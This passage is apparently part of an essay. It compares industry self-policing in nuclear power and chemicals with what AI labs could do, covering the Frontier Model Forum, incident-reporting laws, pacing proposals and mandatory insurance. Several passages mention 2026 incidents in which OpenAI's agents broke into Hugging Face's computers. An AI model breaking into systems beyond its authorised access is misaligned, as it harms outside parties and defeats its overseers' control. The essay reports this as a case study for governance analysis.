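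That December the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) quotes INPO's founding chairman as saying, "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." The quotation comes from *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), the first detailed history of the institute.

Most of the utilities were local monopolies, an advantage that AI labs lack. A household that no longer trusted its utility couldn't buy electricity from a safer one, so an accident at one utility did considerable harm to the others and sent them almost no new customers.

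The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for oil companies. At the time, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years. Each team had about 20 people, of whom a third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and a third came from other utilities just for that inspection. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site and up to two more writing their report. INPO then shared useful lessons with every plant without naming the site.

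INPO graded each site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, its president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and read out everyone's grades. About 40% of sites got a 1, and only 10 to 15% got a 3 or 4. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant the plant had to shut down, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

A poor INPO grade meant higher insurance premiums as well as embarrassment in front of 25 peers. Utilities insure their plants against damage and lost output through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by its customers. It charged sites with good INPO grades less. A utility that left INPO would have had to arrange equally strict oversight or risk losing its insurance, and none had ever tried. INPO's budget was $99 million in 2010, or roughly $950,000 per reactor. Each utility paid according to how many reactors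 it owned, so none could leave its share of the bill to the others.

INPO showed its strength at Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, where its inspectors reported serious problems from 1984 onwards. Some workers were asleep on the job. For years, INPO wrote letters and held more inspections without getting the changes it wanted. Then the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down because of these concerns. An INPO panel condemned the owner's plan for restarting it, and several top executives lost their jobs.

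I think this case shows how much INPO depended on the regulator. Peer pressure had failed at Peach Bottom, and the plant changed only after the regulator used its legal power to close it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) likewise describes the regulator's power to revoke licences as an important last resort when pressure from other utilities isn't enough.

A shared reputation can also give companies a reason to hide information. Trout recounts that when the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging information about both companies began to come out. Other nuclear utilities pressed them to settle, and they abruptly did. The settlement protected the industry's reputation by keeping the public from learning more about the accident.

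The nuclear industry's safety record improved over INPO's first 30 years. According to the National Commission, plants had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns, and the rate of radiation accidents fell to a sixth of its 1980s level. Wolak and Taylor credit INPO's monitoring and incentives for part of the industry's success in managing risk.

It is hard to say how much of this trend INPO caused. Every nuclear utility joined, so there are no non-members to compare, and the regulator, the insurer and the plants' equipment all changed over the same years. I think INPO probably helped a lot, because its inspections were frequent and its penalties were real.

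### The chemical industry after Bhopal

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the American chemical industry's reputation suffered. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, and that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another.

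In 1989 the chemical industry's main American trade association required its members to join Responsible Care, a programme that had begun in Canada. The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but did not say what results a company had to achieve. A company could in principle meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress and sent in a form signed by its chief executive. By 2000 the association had not expelled any member for failing to comply.

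King and Lenox tested whether members of Responsible Care cut their toxic emissions faster than other chemical companies between 1990 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and type. Members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so the study is better evidence that the programme didn't help than that it did harm. The industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half in this period, which the association could easily have presented as a success for the programme.

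Companies chose whether to join, which makes it hard to compare members with non-members. Members already polluted more than average before joining, and they may have joined because they found pollution hard to reduce. Controlling for fixed differences between companies partly addresses this problem, but Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that this control relies on the few companies that joined or left during the study.

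Their published version, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. To separate the programme's effect from companies' reasons for joining, it uses factors that made a company more likely to join but should not have affected the plant's own pollution, such as the characteristics of the company's other plants. Joining raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution was falling by about 4% a year across the sample, so the increase offset roughly four years of decline.

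The same two researchers found nearly the opposite for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69%. When they matched members with similar non-members, the figure was 0.66, which would be a fall of about 15% from the same starting point. The true effect could lie outside that range, but both methods suggest that members had fewer accidents.

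One possible explanation is that the programme improved the aspects of safety that people notice. An explosion makes the news and frightens the neighbours, but few people would notice that a plant emits 16% more of a toxic chemical than it otherwise might. If AI labs policed themselves in the same way, I'd expect them to get better at preventing public break-ins before they got better at finding problems that outsiders can't see.

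Outside inspection did not clearly help either, at least with accidents. The programme began to require independent certification in 2005. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, compared members and non-members at 1,136 sites between 1996 and 2010 and found no significant effect on accidents. A certificate that a company follows certain procedures is a much weaker check than an INPO grade, which measures how well a plant runs.

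### A better reputation without better safety

Responsible Care seems to have worked better at protecting the industry's reputation. Barnett and King examined how chemical companies' share prices moved in the five days after an accident, usually a fairly small one, at another company.

| Period | Average effect on other companies in the same line of business |
|---|---|
| Before Bhopal | −0.3% |
| Between Bhopal and Responsible Care | −1.1% |
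| After Responsible Care began | About zero |

The time that had passed since Bhopal did not explain the change, as it might have if the public were simply forgetting the disaster. The improvement also came from accidents at member companies, which after 1989 hurt other companies' shares less than before, whether or not those companies had joined. Members kept paying for a benefit that nonmembers also received, which is more than the ten-company example would predict.

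Investors may have had a good reason to worry less. If members really were having fewer accidents, investors could infer less about the industry from a single accident than before. But Barnett and King suspect that companies mainly got better at talking to their neighbours, which would have helped whatever their safety record. They did not measure how much companies communicated, so this is still a guess. One city manager who had toured an Exxon plant said he no longer had his earlier fears because he had learned about its precautions, though learning that they existed is different from learning whether they had improved.

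King and Lenox describe a worse possibility, in which a programme acts as a "smoke screen". Without the programme, companies would respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders could use those differences to tell careful companies from careless ones. Once the companies all adopt the same code, they look alike. Careless companies gain the most from this, so they have the most reason to join.

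Good public relations can also remove companies' reason to police each other. In the ten-company example, suppose a campaign persuades the public not to blame the other nine for one company's accident. The upgrade still costs $10 million, but now it saves only the $3 million that the company itself would have lost. The other nine no longer have a reason to press for the upgrade, so the company is less likely to make it.

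Responsible Care did get stricter. According to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, later research found that members had become more likely to have management systems that reduced their toxic waste. The early failures are still a good reason to ask who checks the members of a trade association's programme and what happens to one that fails, though they don't mean that every such programme is for show.

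### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is the closest thing AI labs have to INPO. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. As the Forum described it, the agreement did not give the Forum power to inspect, grade or punish labs. Trout calls the Forum a possible "germ" of a body like INPO, with a very long way to go.

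The break-ins of 2026 suggest that the sharing has not worked very well. Under a system like INPO's, the warning signs that OpenAI's staff saw in May would ideally have gone to every lab with OpenAI's name removed. Anthropic began searching its own tests only after OpenAI's public announcement in July. There is no public sign that OpenAI sent a private warning, though it may have sent one that nobody acted on.

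AI resembles nuclear power in having only a few leading companies, which should make self-policing easier. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* explains that the oil industry would find INPO's model hard to copy because it has many more companies, more varied technology and secret techniques to protect. But AI labs, like oil companies, have secrets to protect. An inspector on loan from OpenAI would learn a great deal about Anthropic's next model in two weeks on site.

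The bigger difference is that AI labs compete for the same customers. Neither leading lab visibly lost business after the July break-ins, so neither has had a clear lesson that the other's accidents can hurt it too. They might learn that from an accident as frightening as Three Mile Island, but it would be much better to start the inspections before one happens.

Even labs that cared only about the public good would have a reason to share what they know. Trout cites the *unilateralist's curse*: when several well-meaning people can each take a risky step alone, whoever most underestimates the risk decides for everybody. Suppose five labs each have a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that a dangerous model is safe to release. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one releases it is 23% (1 − 0.95⁵), and with ten labs it is 40%. Showing each other their evidence before a release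 would lower that risk, provided they were willing to listen.

American competition law makes self-policing harder because it restricts how far companies can go in punishing each other for breaking a joint agreement. This is one reason Responsible Care was so lenient. An agreement between AI labs to delay releasing their models would look a lot like a cartel.

An industry also has to decide who should run such a body. The National Commission found that the American Petroleum Institute, which wrote many of the oil industry's safety standards, was also the industry's main lobbyist. People in the industry said the institute's standards had come to express the "lowest common denominator", which nearly every company could already meet. Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists its exclusive focus on nuclear safety as one of five reasons it works.

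### Confidential reports and public ones

Governments have started to require some of the reporting that labs don't organise themselves. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law keeps the reports out of public records, but from 2027 the office must publish a yearly summary without company names. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is tiny for a company with tens of billions in revenue.

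The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines of two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harms. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. For Anthropic, whose annualised revenue was $65 billion in July, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion.

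Without such duties, the record of AI incidents depends on volunteers. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, looked at two public databases and found that neither offers an incentive to report. In one, four named people had submitted about half of the incidents.

Confidential reporting makes it easier for a company to be honest. INPO's inspectors could write bluntly because only the utility's managers, other chief executives and a few others would learn the results. But customers who never see the reports can't choose the more careful company. This didn't matter much in nuclear power, because electricity customers couldn't change supplier and the insurer rewarded good plants instead. AI customers can change supplier, but the laws in California and the EU do little to help them choose.

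Publishing every report might not help them either. Suppose lab A has 10 incidents in a year and finds 80% of them, while lab B has 30 and finds 20%. Lab A reports 8 and lab B reports 6, so the more careful lab looks worse. Something like this may already be happening to Anthropic, whose detailed reports supplied most of the incidents that METR assessed.

I think the best arrangement would keep the raw reports confidential but publish results from the same outside tests for every lab. A lab could then admit its mistakes without falling behind a rival that hides them, and customers could still see which labs do well. But public grades would give each lab its own reputation in place of the shared one. A lab with a good grade would gain customers from a lab with a bad one, so it would have less reason to help that lab improve. The chief executives of INPO's member utilities lent each other staff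 partly because they had nothing to gain from each other's failures.

### Asking the government to set the pace

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its break-in, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. A letter with that many signatures takes time to organise, so the break-in may not have prompted it.

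Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, with support from Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei set out what a law might require of the leading labs:

- risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the labs
- government power to block risky training
- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one

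Amodei opposes a general pause. A law requiring American labs to slow down would deal with both obstacles to a voluntary agreement. Each lab would know that its American rivals had to slow down too, and competition law would not prevent them from doing so together.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios, meaning that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it, often to keep out newcomers. The worry is reasonable, because if complying cost $50 million a year, it would take less than 0.1% of Anthropic's annualised revenue but a quarter of the revenue of a start-up that earns $200 million. An industry's own standards can also become the government's, as the petroleum institute's did.

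But the petroleum institute mostly fought stricter rules, while Amodei is asking for some that would hurt Anthropic. Outside evaluators could find embarrassing problems, and officials with the power to block training could use it against a company they already dislike, as Anthropic learned in June. The waiting period would also slow the leading labs relative to any foreign developer that ignored it. Whether the law protected big labs from competition would depend on details such as whether it exempted small developers and who wrote the tests. I don't think the objection defeats the proposal, but it is a good reason not to let the labs write the tests.

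The record of voluntary schemes also makes me doubt that AI labs could police themselves without a law. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Its chairman ended the programme in 2008, during the financial crisis, and called it "fundamentally flawed".

### Whether insurers could supply the discipline

Trout argues that insurers could help police AI labs, as they helped police nuclear power. An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster at a lab has a reason to inspect the lab, charge it more if it is careless and refuse to cover it if it won't improve. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance business, though it did not fund the research.

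Insurance can also make a company less careful, because somebody else pays for its accidents. Economists call this *moral hazard*. Insurance improves safety only if the insurer's inspections and prices reduce risk more than moral hazard increases it. Trout thinks that because customers already punish a lab for everyday errors such as invented facts, insurance is most likely to improve safety for rare disasters that hurt outsiders. The labs' customers seem to have ignored these harms in 2026.

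Trout doesn't expect this to happen by itself, and proposes a law requiring the leading labs to buy insurance that covers only catastrophes, preferably from a mutual they own together. No lab could use an insurer that it alone owned. The mutual would inspect its members and pay for safety research that none of them would fund alone, and the law could protect it from competition rules.

The nuclear example supports the part about a mutual. Before Three Mile Island, an ordinary insurance company already covered the utilities' liability to the public, and the accident happened anyway. In 1975 Congress had also made every reactor owner share the cost of a major accident at any plant, with payment due only after the accident. This shared liability apparently wasn't enough to make owners create a mutual or an effective inspection body, which they did only after they had been through a disaster.

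I'm less convinced that the price of insurance would change labs' behaviour much. Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion. If a lab had a 1% chance each year of causing that much harm, a fair premium would be about $200 million. Halving the risk would save the lab $100 million a year, only about 0.15% of Anthropic's annualised revenue. A lab worth more than a trillion dollars could also pay a $20 billion claim itself, so it already has a reason to avoid one if the courts would hold it responsible. Insurers couldn't come close to covering a disaster too big for such a lab to pay for.

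Nuclear utilities also had more of their own property at stake than AI labs do. Their mutual insurer covers damage to the plant and the cost of an outage, and a melted reactor is an enormous loss to its owner. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the damage was to another company's computers. An AI insurer would pay only if a victim could show that the lab was liable, so it might save money by helping the lab hide evidence rather than by making the lab safer. Trout recommends clear, strict liability rules to reduce this danger.

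Insurers would have to set prices with almost no history of AI disasters to go on. Trout finds that they generally manage to price dangers they can identify, but struggle with those nobody has thought of. A mutual insurer with only a handful of member labs would also have trouble spreading its losses, especially if one flaw affected several labs' models at once.

The threat to withdraw cover would be a much stronger incentive than the premium. If a lab could not legally train or sell its most capable models without insurance, an insurer could stop the lab from operating by refusing to renew its policy. The insurer would then have roughly the power that the nuclear regulator used at Peach Bottom, but only because a government had made insurance compulsory.
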